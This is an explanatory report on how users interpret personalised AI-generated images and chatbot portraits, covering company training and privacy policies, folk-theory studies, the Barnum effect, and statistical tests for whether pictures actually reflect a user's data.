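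A trained image generator does not normally look up stored photos, though it can sometimes memorise and reproduce parts of its training data. If it did work by fetching pictures, a family photo that got into its collection could turn up in a stranger's results.

The search-engine idea has persisted since the early tools. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites an interview study in which ChatGPT users held the same belief about text. It also summarizes *Hoovered up as a data point*, a survey of British users by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025). According to that summary, few people used the privacy controls, and many misjudged what happens when they opt out of training or delete their data. The largest survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), covers 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom and reports that most did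 not know that companies can train models on their data or that users can opt out.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the policies of six American developers and finds that all of them train on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out. So although the Chinese participants who equated memory with training misunderstood how memory works, they had reason to suspect that a company might train on the conversation a memory came from.

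The opposite mistake spread in November 2025, when a post on X warned Gmail users that Google had automatically opted them in to AI training on all their private messages. Google denied this, according to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*. The settings named in the post control whether Google uses people's content to personalise its services for them.

### What Google says about training

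Google executive Josh Woodward needed his minivan's licence plate number at a tyre shop, and Gemini found it in one of his photos. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) writes that Google does not train the model directly on that photo, but does train on material such as his question and Gemini's answer, after steps to filter or obscure personal details. For personalised pictures, Google likewise says that the Gemini app does not train directly on a user's private photo library.

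The word "directly" matters because, for AI Mode in Search, Google says it trains on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" that its software produces from people's emails, files and photos while responding to their requests. When an email is short, the summary may be the entire email. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* quotes a passage from Google's documentation for the Gemini app that begins in almost the same words. A holiday photo could therefore stay out of the training data while a sentence describing it, or a cartoon made from it, goes in.

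The rules also depend on whether Gemini finds a photo in a user's Google Photos library or the user uploads it from there. If she uploads it, Google treats it like the rest of the chat and uses it to improve its services, with help from human reviewers, as long as a setting called Keep activity is on. A third rule covers Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and Slides. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google does not train its models on users' content there, even when someone asks for an image for a slide.

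Turning off the "Keep activity" setting in the Gemini app excludes future chats from training, unless the user sends feedback. It also disconnects the app from Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace. Temporary chats are excluded from training too, but Google offers them as a way to talk without personalisation. Under these terms, a user cannot have the Gemini app use her email to make a picture and also keep that chat out of training.

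Deletion has limits too. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes her copy, though the chat is no longer linked to her account. If she removes a photo from a connected library, Gemini's responses may take days to reflect the change.

### Portraits as proof

Most people never read these documents, and many have tried to find out what a chatbot knows by asking for a picture. In a version popular in February 2026, users uploaded a photo of themselves and asked for a caricature of them and their job, "based on everything you know about me". TechRadar's *I tried the new ChatGPT caricature trend* describes one result, which showed a science and technology reporter surrounded by books and coffee, with two dogs much like the writer's own playing outside the window. The writer was "shocked how well" the chatbot knew him. The picture also included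 a "Press" mug he doesn't own, though he found it close enough to some of his real mugs.

A post in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Caricature Trend Guide* reads: "It knows way too much about me... maybe I should cut my hair." If this user followed the usual instructions, ChatGPT could see her hair in the photo she had just uploaded. She was joking, but people can easily mistake something they just gave a chatbot for something it remembered about them.

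Pictures made without a photo show more clearly what the software selects. During an earlier craze, Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to draw my life with this viral prompt* reported that its writer, a casual user, got a picture of a life consisting of weight loss, hockey and golf. This is probably because a chatbot's information about a person comes from what she has asked it about, so someone who discusses her diet with ChatGPT and her marriage only with friends will get a picture about her diet.

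Connected photo libraries can lead to similar mistakes. Woodward warns that Gemini might infer from hundreds of pictures of a man at a golf course that he loves golf, when he goes only because his son plays.

In the first TechRadar article, ChatGPT drew the writer as a dog in formal wear. He told it to save several facts, including that he was human and had a chihuahua called Cabbage, and then got a comic strip that showed him as a man. He took this as a successful correction. The saved facts may have caused the change, but he had also asked for a new picture, and he thought that trying again would have been enough to change the first result.

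Other errors are more painful. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, the reporter asked for an image based on what ChatGPT remembered and got a portrait with a wedding ring, despite no longer being married. Axios connects this to "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty", a phrase the blogger Eric Meyer coined after Facebook showed him a cheerful review of his year with pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. Google's Woodward writes that Gemini may also handle relationship changes such as divorces badly.

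In January 2026 people used a different prompt, "Create an image of how I treat you", to ask what the chatbot thought of them. The results included exhausted robots buried in paperwork or chained to computers. Firstpost's *How overworked is your ChatGPT?* (2026) called them "funny and eerily accurate". But people had nothing to check the pictures against. The software may have drawn on old conversations, but the overworked robot is such a common idea that it could have produced the images without them. One person ran the prompt with memory switched off and still got a cosy scene of a robot with a friend.

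### What a portrait can and cannot reveal

A detail in a picture is evidence of stored data only if the generator would have been unlikely to draw it otherwise. Probability theory expresses this as a rule for updating odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored}\mid\text{detail})}{P(\text{not stored}\mid\text{detail})}=\frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{not stored})}\times\frac{P(\text{detail}\mid\text{stored})}{P(\text{detail}\mid\text{not stored})}$$

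The left side is the odds that the system had the information, after someone has seen the detail. The first fraction on the right is the odds before they saw it, and the second is how often the detail would appear if the system had the information, divided by how often it would appear if the system didn't.

People who post their generated portraits often list mugs and three-legged cats together as things the chatbot knew, though a mug is much weaker evidence of what is in its notes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator puts a mug on 60% of all desks, and on 90% when its notes mention coffee. Seeing a mug then makes it 1.5 times as likely that the notes mention coffee. If the generator draws a three-legged cat in one picture out of a thousand, but in half the pictures for people whose notes mention one, seeing the cat makes it 500 times as likely that the notes mention it.

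An odd enough detail in an image can show that personal information reached the system, but not how. For example, a developer's dog picture came back with a sign naming a town he had mentioned in an earlier chat.

ChatGPT may have a note about someone's illness even if their portrait doesn't refer to it, because a picture has room for only a few things and the model selects which to include. A portrait also can't show whether a company has trained a model on someone's data, because the model can produce even a very accurate picture just by looking up a note.

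Users have better places to look, though none is complete. ChatGPT users can check their list of saved memories. Gemini users have the Sources button and a summary of what Gemini has learned about them that they can read and edit. The Axios reporter could have looked for a note about a marriage and deleted it. If there wasn't one, the ring may have come from an old chat that the list doesn't show, or the generator may have put a ring on an adult's hand without using any personal data.

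## How do people work out a theory of the generator, and what changes their minds?

People tend to work out how a picture came about by reasoning backwards from the picture itself, and few check a list of saved memories first. They usually start with an idea of the generator borrowed from something familiar, such as a search engine, a collage maker, an artist or a mind. When a picture surprises them by not fitting that idea, they come up with an explanation, perhaps test it, and then either revise the idea or find an excuse for the result.

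Suppose a user thinks the generator finds photos online. She asks for a dog in a living room and gets one with five legs, so she decides that the software must also stick photos together. To check, she asks for a cat. If the cat has four legs, she can keep her theory by concluding that the software found a better photo this time.

Each study below covers some of these steps, but none followed the same people through all of them. Almost all the evidence concerns image generators in general, with prompts unrelated to the participants' own lives.

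### From the picture to a rule, and back

*How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?* (Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about how they explained the output of Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. Their ideas varied widely, and some of their folk theories seem specific to image generators. They also attributed various "mental states" to the model. They built their theories both inductively, generalizing from particular pictures, and deductively, using a general idea to explain particular pictures.

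*How do people experience the images created by generative artificial intelligence?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, covers people's reactions to the pictures and quotes the interviews at length. In sessions of about two hours, participants first described 20 pictures without knowing where they came from. The interviewer then told them that an AI had made each one from the prompt "Representation of ____", completed with a single word such as "love", "house" or "microscope". Participants then saw a heat map for each picture, a coloured overlay marking the parts that mattered most in representing the word.

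The quotations show both routes. A doctoral student in computer science thought the picture for "house" looked "a bit like the Simpsons" and concluded that the model had been trained on many pictures of North American houses. She was reasoning by induction, and she was probably right. A teacher relied more on a general premise, that the machine "doesn't invent things" and learns from images people have made. She connected a picture of night with work and the city, so she took it as a sign of how much society values productivity. Her premise is reasonable, but almost any picture would have been consistent with it.

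People also spoke of the generator as if it had a mind. One designer said that the arm of the microscope was "very important to him", using the Italian for "he", and that he evidently knew more than she did. Another felt that the pictures came from "an irrational being". A third worried that the technology might gain "a certain type of independence". Someone who thinks this way can treat every detail in a picture as a choice and ask what the generator meant by it. Several KAIST participants interpreted details this way when they thought the AI had picked up their feelings and put them into clouds.

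The interview setup made theories of this kind more likely. Fifteen of the 20 people had never used an image generator, and none typed a prompt during the study. They saw only one picture for each word, so they couldn't see what else the same prompt might have produced.

### What people do with a surprise

Many of the pictures struck participants as strange, which made them uneasy. Rapp and colleagues describe several ways people dealt with this.

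The picture generated for "love" showed one person alone on a bench. A computer scientist said that "AI got it wrong here, honestly", because love takes two people, and suspected that the technology could not grasp this. A doctor thought of unrequited love in literature and decided that the generator had drawn on that. Neither explanation allows for the possibility that a different random seed would have put two people on the bench.

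Others blamed themselves when they could not understand a picture. One designer could not see why the generator had drawn "wisdom" as a winged figure like an angel. He called himself "super ignorant" and wondered if there was an angel who guarded wisdom. People who think this way can take even the strangest picture as a sign that the generator knows more than they do.

The heat maps changed some people's minds, particularly those with no technical or design background. The teacher had thought the lenses were the most important part of the microscope, but when the heat map highlighted the stand, she argued that it mattered because it holds everything else in place. A product designer reasoned that glasses and telescopes have lenses too, so the stand might be more distinctive. A social worker took the word "heat" more literally and suggested that the bright areas, such as the door of the house,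 were "the points touched most by humans".

The designer's argument is good, but nothing in the study shows that it is right. A heat map shows which part of a picture a word affected most, but not why. The interviewer had also told participants that the maps showed what was important to the AI, which invited them to look for a reason. Rapp and colleagues conclude that participants preferred a far-fetched interpretation to none. So people do revise their theories when evidence seems to come from inside the machine, sometimes more readily than the evidence justifies.

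### Trying it out

People who use a generator themselves can try another prompt and look at the new result, which the Italian interviewees could not do. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) reports three linked studies of how visual artists and hobbyists learn to use these tools.

The researchers began by watching eight people explore Leonardo AI, an image generator, and interviewing them. Most learned by trial and error. One man, who used AI to design posters for his coffee shop, described his method as "all try and fail" but preferred it to paying for help. Most wanted to understand how the system interprets a prompt, but the vocabulary made this difficult. One person ignored the labels and typed in "the box that looks like it's for typing".

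A survey of 159 artists and hobbyists found tutorials more popular than the interviews had suggested. About 53% preferred third-party tutorials, such as YouTube videos, 30% preferred to experiment, and 13% preferred the toolmakers' own tutorials. Nearly all of those who preferred tutorials had tried technical ones, on topics like neural networks and training, but roughly half found them unhelpful. Among people who didn't prefer tutorials, the most common reason for this was confusing terminology. The paper's percentages work out to 20 of these 54 people, and all 20 used digital tools in their art only sometimes, rarely or never. The respondents came largely from online art communities and the researchers' own contacts, so the figures describe people who were already interested.

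For the third study, Liu and colleagues built Peek-Box, a comic-style tutorial without jargon that shows a picture before explaining it. In one part, users flip cards to see how small changes to a prompt alter the result, and learn that the model may miss some details. An early version let people click on objects in a living room to read about each one. The team dropped this feature after two computer vision researchers warned that it would suggest the AI reasons object by object, when it actually learns patterns across huge numbers of pictures.

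Seventeen people then used another generator, OpenArt AI, for four tasks of up to seven minutes each. They made two pictures from text and two from other pictures. For each kind, they did one task with Peek-Box and one by experimenting, and the researchers varied the order.

Before starting, ten of the 17 participants agreed that they understood how image generators work. When they explained how, five people described a system that searches for online images and combines them, and another five described one that retrieves results from an existing dataset. Visitors to the Finnish open evening in 2022 had similar ideas. One artist there thought the system "fetches images from the repository" and merges them.

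All ten people with these beliefs had used image generators before, including four of the five participants who had used one at least ten times. The three people who had never used one did not hold these beliefs, though they may have had no theory to offer. The numbers are small, but they suggest that practice alone does little to correct the search-engine idea.

It makes sense that people think generators find pictures online, because they can rarely tell from a finished picture that this is wrong. A picture found online and one a generator has just made can look the same, and users don't see where either came from. The idea has also become partly true of some products, since ChatGPT's "thinking mode" can search the web before it draws.

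### Blaming the prompt

When a picture came out wrong, participants in Liu and colleagues' third study often blamed the wording of their prompts. A graphic designer suspected his own prompt and added, "I don't think it's AI's problem". Another man said the AI "has tried its best to answer my instructions". Liu and colleagues note that these participants were indirectly blaming themselves, when they could have considered the model's limits or the variation built into the process. The title of *Is It AI or Is It Me?* (2024), an interview study of how 19 people write, judge and refine their prompts, reflects this uncertainty.

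This theory is partly right, since rewording a prompt often helps. But it leaves the user with only that remedy and no reason to stop trying it, because any failed prompt could have been worded better.

After using Peek-Box, some participants changed how they explained their results. A photographer first believed that "AI will go around the web to look for pictures of dog", but by the end he was wondering how much detail he could include before he overloaded the system. A participant with a background in architecture had believed that more detail in a prompt always meant more detail in the picture. When her instruction to "zoom in" had no effect, she thought the generator might have given priority to other words, as described in the tutorial.

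Her new theory was more accurate than her earlier, simple theory about prompts, but she had no proof that it explained this particular picture. It still didn't account for chance, and another seed might have given her the close-up.

Sixteen of the 17 said the tutorial had helped them understand how the AI makes pictures from text, and 15 said the same about pictures made from other pictures. On a five-point scale, they rated their confusion at 2.33 with the tutorial and 2.68 without it, and their satisfaction at 3.91 with it and 3.36 without. Liu and colleagues rightly use these ratings only as background to what people said. Most participants had also felt that they understood generators before the tutorial, when many were wrong. Some also didn't like admitting confusion. The graphic designer rated himself "not confused" on a task that called for a cat, although his first few pictures had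 no cat. He later admitted that it had been "a little bit confusing".

Liu and colleagues write that many participants still preferred to experiment, although they name only four who resisted the tutorial. These four feared that it would limit their creative instincts. One spoke of "following my own guidance from inside" but said he would recommend the tutorial to newcomers in his field. Another participant, an interactive artist, objected that knowing how the tool works doesn't necessarily get you a better picture.

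Liu and colleagues relate this to the "active user paradox", the tendency to skip the instructions and start the task even when reading them would help. They add that creative people want to protect their freedom. Someone who wants an attractive picture can stop when she gets one, whatever she believes about how it was made. She would have more reason to get the theory right if she wanted to know whether the picture reflected her diary, but the study did not look at people with that goal.

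### One changed entry

Changing an entry to see how the image changes feels like a test of how the generator works, though it isn't always one. The woman from the start of this report, who logs her steps, mood and diary every evening, enters her mood as "tired" and gets a grey, empty street. She changes the entry to "calm" and gets a sunny harbour, so she concludes that the app draws her mood. The KAIST participants who changed their step counts or music to see what would happen reasoned similarly.

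She may be right, but she changed more than one word. The app also picked a new seed, and the language model may have worded the rest of the prompt differently. Suppose she scores each picture for brightness. The difference between her two scores is then

$$B_{\text{calm}}-B_{\text{tired}}=(\mu_{\text{calm}}-\mu_{\text{tired}})+(\varepsilon_{\text{calm}}-\varepsilon_{\text{tired}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of all the pictures the app would make from an entry, and $\varepsilon$ is how far chance pushed one picture above or below that average. The first bracket is the effect of her entry, and the second is luck. She sees only their total, so with one picture for each entry, she can't tell which bracket a big difference came from.

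Even if the app ignored her mood and drew a sunny scene half the time, she would get a dull picture followed by a sunny one in a quarter of such trials.

Repeating the pictures separates the two effects. If she makes $n$ pictures from each entry and compares the averages, the typical size of the luck in the comparison is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical spread among pictures made from the same entry. With one picture each, luck contributes about $1.4\sigma$, and with ten each, only about $0.45\sigma$. The repeats also show her how large $\sigma$ is, which a single picture can't do.

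If nine of ten "calm" pictures are sunny but only two of ten "tired" ones are, she has good reason to think that the entry matters. A split at least this lopsided in favour of "calm" would turn up only about once in 365 tries if the entry made no difference. If the counts were six and five, the sunny harbour was probably luck. She should ask someone who doesn't know which entry led to which picture to sort the pictures, because she expects calm ones to look sunny. A similar blind test can show whether a picture carries the data at all.

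Using the same seed for both entries would remove one source of chance, but most consumer apps don't offer this. Even with the same seed, the language model could change its wording, and a result from one seed might not hold for others.

The easiest check is to press "regenerate" a few times before changing anything. If the image changes from a grey street to a harbour without an edit, then getting a harbour after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

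Timing can also mislead a user, because people usually change something after a picture they dislike. Suppose that one picture in five disappoints her, whatever the wording. After each bad picture, the next one will please her four times out of five, and she will credit whatever she changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, helps explain why people have such faith in rewording a prompt. It would equally reinforce a false theory, such as that the app draws better on certain days.

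### Which theories survive

Theories that make a definite prediction are the easiest to overturn. The idea that a more detailed prompt always produces a more detailed picture fails as soon as the generator leaves out something in the prompt. The teacher gave up her idea about the lenses because a heat map could contradict it. Ideas such as "the AI knows more than I do", "the AI is stupid" and "my prompt was bad" are much harder to overturn, since each can explain any picture after the fact.

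Side-by-side comparisons seem to work better than single surprising results. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023) describes an interactive tool that shows how Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a picture and lets users compare the images from different versions of a prompt. In a study with 56 participants, non-experts learned substantially from it. Such a comparison shows the effect of the wording only if the seed and settings stay the same. A good tool can keep them fixed, while the woman with the diary app has to rely on repetition.

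The way a system presents itself can change what people believe about it, even if they learn nothing about how it works. In *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement* (Rezwana and Maher, 2022), 38 people tried two designs of an AI that creates things with its user, and found it more personal and more intelligent when it communicated with them. A chatbot that makes pictures and chats about them may therefore encourage people to think it has a mind, however it generates them.

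People don't always settle on one theory. *Aesthetic Experience and Educational Value in Co-creating Art with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 112 people, mostly university students, who made art with AI. About 69% agreed that they were the director and the AI merely carried out instructions, and 41% agreed that they and the AI were equal partners. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 11 people must have agreed with both. Someone may feel like a director while typing and like a partner when the picture turns out better than expected. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew more about AI were more likely to see it as a partner, while less experienced users often saw it as a tool to direct.

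Some artists hold theories of the generator that a bad picture can't disprove. *Generative AI in Creative Practice* (Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, 2024) reports on online workshops with 15 artists from ten countries who already used image generators in their work. The artists saw the generator partly as an everyday tool for sketching ideas and explaining them to collaborators, and partly as an artistic medium with its own properties, like clay or film. Those who saw it as a medium counted glitches among its properties and believed that engineers who removed the errors were damaging it. One feared that generators would become "stencils as opposed to pencils".

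Shelby and colleagues use "folk theory" broadly, to include beliefs about what the technology is for and who it harms. Their participants had heard a short talk on how the models work and were probably more favourable to them than most artists, as the researchers acknowledge. The workshops are therefore weak evidence of what artists in general think happens inside a generator, but they show how much people's purposes affect what they count as evidence against their theory. One artist from the UK preferred the "blurry, smudgy" footage from an older kind of generator because it seemed closer to lived experience than crisp film. Someone who had asked for a picture of her late mother's kitchen would probably see the same blur as proof that the system had no information about what the kitchen looked like.

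## How much of the picture comes from the data, and why does it feel personal anyway?

When someone asks an app to draw her day, only part of the picture comes from her diary entry. The rest comes from the language model that writes the prompt, the art style it picks, the image generator's tendencies and the random seed. She can't see which part came from where, so she may attribute a mood to her diary when it came from the art style.

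Park and colleagues printed two of the KAIST app's prompts in full, so readers can roughly separate what came from the data from what the model added. One prompt produced P7's bamboo forest. Two numbers, her step count and heart rate, can't specify mist, a brook and birds, so GPT-4 must have supplied nearly everything in the scene except the art style, which came from the researchers' list. Her numbers may have influenced the calm mood, but outsiders can't check because the researchers withheld participants' data for privacy.

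The other prompt was for P5, who tracked her habits. It describes a river at evening, where a crane represents "quiet determination and steady progress" and long shadows symbolise "the upcoming challenges". P5 rated her habits each day and gave a reason, so the "steady progress" may well have come from her entry. "The upcoming challenges" would suit almost anyone trying to keep up a habit. The Impressionist style came from the list.

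Although the two women entered different kinds of data, both prompts open with a "serene" scene and go on to soft light and gently running water. Two prompts picked out by the researchers are weak evidence, but they suggest that GPT-4 tended to write this sort of scene whatever data it was given. P8 thought her usual music explained why she kept getting nature scenes, but she might have got them from a step count too.

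### Checking participants' readings against the rules

P1 decided that the AI used colours to represent her emotions, and she was partly right. GPT-4 had to extract keywords from each entry, and these could include colours and moods. Her form had a field for the day's mood, so GPT-4 could have chosen grey because she had written that she was sad.

But the rules contained no code matching colours to feelings, and GPT-4 interpreted each entry afresh. Two other rules required it to vary the mood and use a different art style for each picture. Style also affects colour, since ink wash painting is mostly black and grey, while Pop Art is bright. The palette P1 made from her pictures therefore reflected both her moods and the styles GPT-4 happened to pick.

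P2, who tracked her screen time, saw pictures of time "beautifully melting away" and wondered if the AI meant that her time was slipping by. Her data included total time, so the theme may have come from there. The melting may have come from Surrealism, which was on the list of styles. Salvador Dalí's limp watches are among the best-known Surrealist images, so a generator trained on a huge number of pictures is likely to draw something similar when a prompt combines Surrealism with time.

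P6's birdcages probably had a similar origin. She also tracked screen time, and the rules forbade GPT-4 to draw a phone or anything else that directly depicted the type of data, so it had to use a metaphor. A cage is an obvious one for a phone habit. GPT-4 couldn't see its earlier pictures, so it couldn't have repeated the cage deliberately. The recurring cage therefore shows that P6 was tracking screen time, which she already knew. The change from an oppressive cage to a freer one might reflect better numbers that week, or it might be chance.

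P3 thought her mid-July pictures showed the city of Daejeon as an island. Her form covered only songs, lyrics and listening times, and the rules banned lettering, so she must have supplied the city's name herself. She also said she hadn't written much explicitly about her decision to study abroad. If the pictures did reflect that decision, they did so through the lyrics she chose. This is possible, since someone thinking of leaving may pick songs about leaving, and GPT-4 could well turn those into an island.

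The seven people who showed their pictures to others came closest to testing such readings, but they asked two different questions. Correctly guessing what data a picture came from shows a link to the data, but agreeing that a picture looks gloomy doesn't show that the gloom came from the data.

### Thirteen sentences from an astrology book

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate portraits of oneself. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer describes demonstrating it on 39 students in his introductory psychology class.

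The students filled in Forer's Diagnostic Interest Blank, a test based on a list of hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so that nobody could see anyone else's sketch. He asked them to rate the test and the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

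| Rating | Students who gave it to the test | Students who gave it to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

*The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review by Dickson and Kelly (1985), reports that students gave the sketch an average rating of 4.3. On average, they accepted 10.2 of its 13 statements as true of themselves. All but one agreed that they sometimes seriously doubted whether they had made the right decision, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

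Forer called such statements "universally valid". They are true of the individual but don't distinguish one person from another, just as having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. Students recognised themselves in the sketch and did not ask how many other people would too.

The students' opinion of the test had even less basis than their opinion of the sketch. Those who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but not to rate the test higher. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that a little agreement was enough for people to accept the whole sketch, and then the test behind it. Similarly, a user who gets one picture that captures her week may decide that the app understands her, and give little weight to the pictures that didn't fit.

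Forer had no comparison group, so his experiment can't show whether students would have preferred a sketch based on their real answers. It does show that high ratings are no evidence that a test works. The effect also appears in much larger groups. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, Gonthier and Thomassin (2024) gave a fake online test to 2,269 psychology students who were about to start their first course on psychological measurement. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists.

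### Why pictures are easy to match

A picture has an advantage over Forer's sketch because it contains no statements that could be wrong. The viewer supplies them, and she has a lot to work with. Suppose that a picture has eight noticeable details and that she remembers ten moments or feelings from the day. This makes 80 possible pairs. If each pair has only a 3% chance of seeming meaningful, the chance that at least one does is

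$$1-0.97^{80}\approx 0.91$$

With these invented numbers, a picture with no link to the day could still seem to fit it nine times out of ten. She would notice the pair that matched and probably never consider the other 79.

People also value a picture more when they know it came from their data. P5 felt "as though I created it" because she had provided the input, and P2 called hers "the one and only image made from my data". Participants used the pictures as wallpaper on their phones and watches. Nobody else would get the same picture as P2, but a new random seed makes almost every picture unique, including those that use no personal data.

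Attractive pictures may be easier to accept too. P3 spoke of an image that "looks sad but also beautiful". Lee, Amores and colleagues (*Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, 2024) found that people more readily believe good news about themselves. They gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing behaviour, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Participants who got negative predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid on a seven-point scale than those who got positive ones. Overall, participants rated the AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as those from personality psychology.

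People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and Lee and colleagues found no evidence that analytical thinkers were more sceptical. The study used text about money, so it is only weak evidence of how people would judge a flattering picture of their week.

### Horoscopes from a chatbot

In October 2024, many people were asking ChatGPT to tell them something about themselves that they might not know. The programmer Simon Willison tried it with only a few notes in ChatGPT's memory, mostly about his software projects, and got a paragraph praising his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity". In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, Willison (2024) attributed this to the Barnum effect. ChatGPT had little information about him except that he had built some tools, and it turned that into a compliment.

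Unlike Forer's sketch, Willison's paragraph contained real details about its subject. It mentioned his data analysis tool, which made the general praise around it seem based on evidence. Similarly, a viewer who recognises her own dog in an AI portrait may also accept the warm light and cheerful clutter as facts about her life, though the generator may add them to everyone's portrait.

Willison advises reading all the stored notes before asking for an insight. When he did this, "the illusion instantly fell apart". This check is less complete now that ChatGPT also draws on recent chats.

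Fortune-telling with chatbots has since become popular in China. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) reports that many of the users who took a clear position on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, called its readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. It attributes this to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to look for confirmation, and selective posting, since startlingly accurate readings make better posts. People probably share AI caricatures selectively too.

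Two experiments from 2026 used chatbots that had real information to work with. In one, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people had 20 short chats with a Google model, which then scored their personality on five traits. They also took a standard questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated moderately (0.38 to 0.58) but differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy of both methods at about 4 out of 5 on every trait.

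Matšenas and colleagues count this as a point in favour of the chatbot. But where the two methods gave different scores, at least one was wrong, and the participants' ratings didn't show which. The study was small, and everyone did the chats first. It also didn't include a fake profile, which participants might have rated 4 as well.

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion over several weeks, and a model then used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But in a blind choice between two charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and only five preferred the AI's. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked the chart based on their own answers about 2% of the time. Most were impressed by the AI even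 though they could tell the charts apart fairly well.

### The mood meter that ran on chance

In all these cases, the description at least contained words that could be true or false. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) tested how people respond to a system whose answers have nothing to do with them.

The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, had already built accurate models that predict people's moods from their journals. They wanted to know how much users' reactions to such a system depended on accuracy, so they built one with no accuracy. Their "E-meter" was a web page with a text box and a gauge. It asked people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. According to a caption, the gauge showed an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was.

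In fact, the gauge moved at random. It reacted only to words of more than four letters, so it would seem to skip uninformative words such as "the" and "of". The researchers also gave it a slight upward or downward bias, so it drifted slowly in one direction as people wrote.

Twelve people tried the system. Four were acquaintances of the researchers, who revised it after each of these four tried it, and eight were volunteers from Reddit. The median accuracy rating was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which meant "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate.

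Several participants tested the meter as they wrote. One noticed that it rose after "father" and again after "trust", and explained that family is nice and trust is good. A meter with an even chance of rising after each word would rise after both one time in four. Another participant added some positive words to the end of a gloomy paragraph and was impressed by how perceptive the meter seemed when it barely reacted.

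People also made excuses for it. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Another first called it somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, then recalled that the other two were very positive and decided it was "rather accurate".

Three participants appeared to believe that the meter could detect how they really felt, beyond what they had written. One thought the text alone should have scored close to neutral, but the meter had gone very negative, and the week had in fact been emotionally challenging. Similarly, when a picture didn't match their entry, several KAIST participants concluded that the system had detected something they had left out.

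Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the ratings were also reasonable, because a meter that drifted up or down would often have matched a person's mood by luck, and someone who saw it match had no obvious reason to rate it poorly. The study had no second group with a working meter, so it doesn't show that people can't tell a working meter from one that doesn't work. It does usefully show that casual testing didn't expose a system that any systematic test would have caught. Springer and Whittaker later ran experiments on whether explaining such a meter changes people's trust in it.

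### Ten days and ten pictures

A matching test is a stricter check and needs no special equipment. Forer mentioned this method in his paper. Trained clinicians who interpreted inkblots and similar tests had done fairly well on it, but it had not supported the claims of people who read character from handwriting.

The woman with the evening diary can try it on her app. She chooses ten entries, and a friend makes a new picture from each and shuffles the pictures. She then matches each picture to an entry, using each entry once. The pictures have to be new because she might remember which evening an old one came from.

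If she is only guessing, each picture has a one in ten chance of landing on the right entry, so she will get one pair right on average. The chance of getting exactly $k$ pairs right is

$$P(k)=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{j=0}^{10-k}\frac{(-1)^j}{j!}$$

which gives these results:

| Correct pairs out of ten | Chance if she is guessing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% |

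Guessing gets two or more right about a quarter of the time, so getting two right is weak evidence, though it may feel like success. Four or more would be good evidence that something from her entries affects the pictures.

A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose three of the pictures have an unmistakable link and the other seven have none. She will match those three, and if she guesses the rest, she will score four or more about 63% of the time. She would therefore miss that threshold more than a third of the time even though a link existed, so after a score of two or three she should repeat the test with ten more entries.

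A stranger should take the same test, with the same entries and pictures. She can leave out any entries she wants to keep private. If the stranger does as well as she does, the words alone are enough to link entry and picture, as when an entry mentions the beach and the picture shows the sea. The picture then illustrates her diary, which may be all she wants, but that doesn't show that the system knows her. If she does clearly better than the stranger over several rounds, the pictures may contain something that only makes sense to someone who lived through those days.

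The stranger, who has only the entry, could also do better than she does, because she can connect her memories of the whole day to almost any picture.

### The data's share

Passing the matching test shows that the data affect the pictures, but not by how much. To measure this, she needs several pictures from each entry. Pictures from the same entry differ because of chance in the wording, the choice of style and the seed, and pictures from different entries also differ because of the data. If pictures from the same entry differ as much as pictures from different entries, the data make no difference that she can see.

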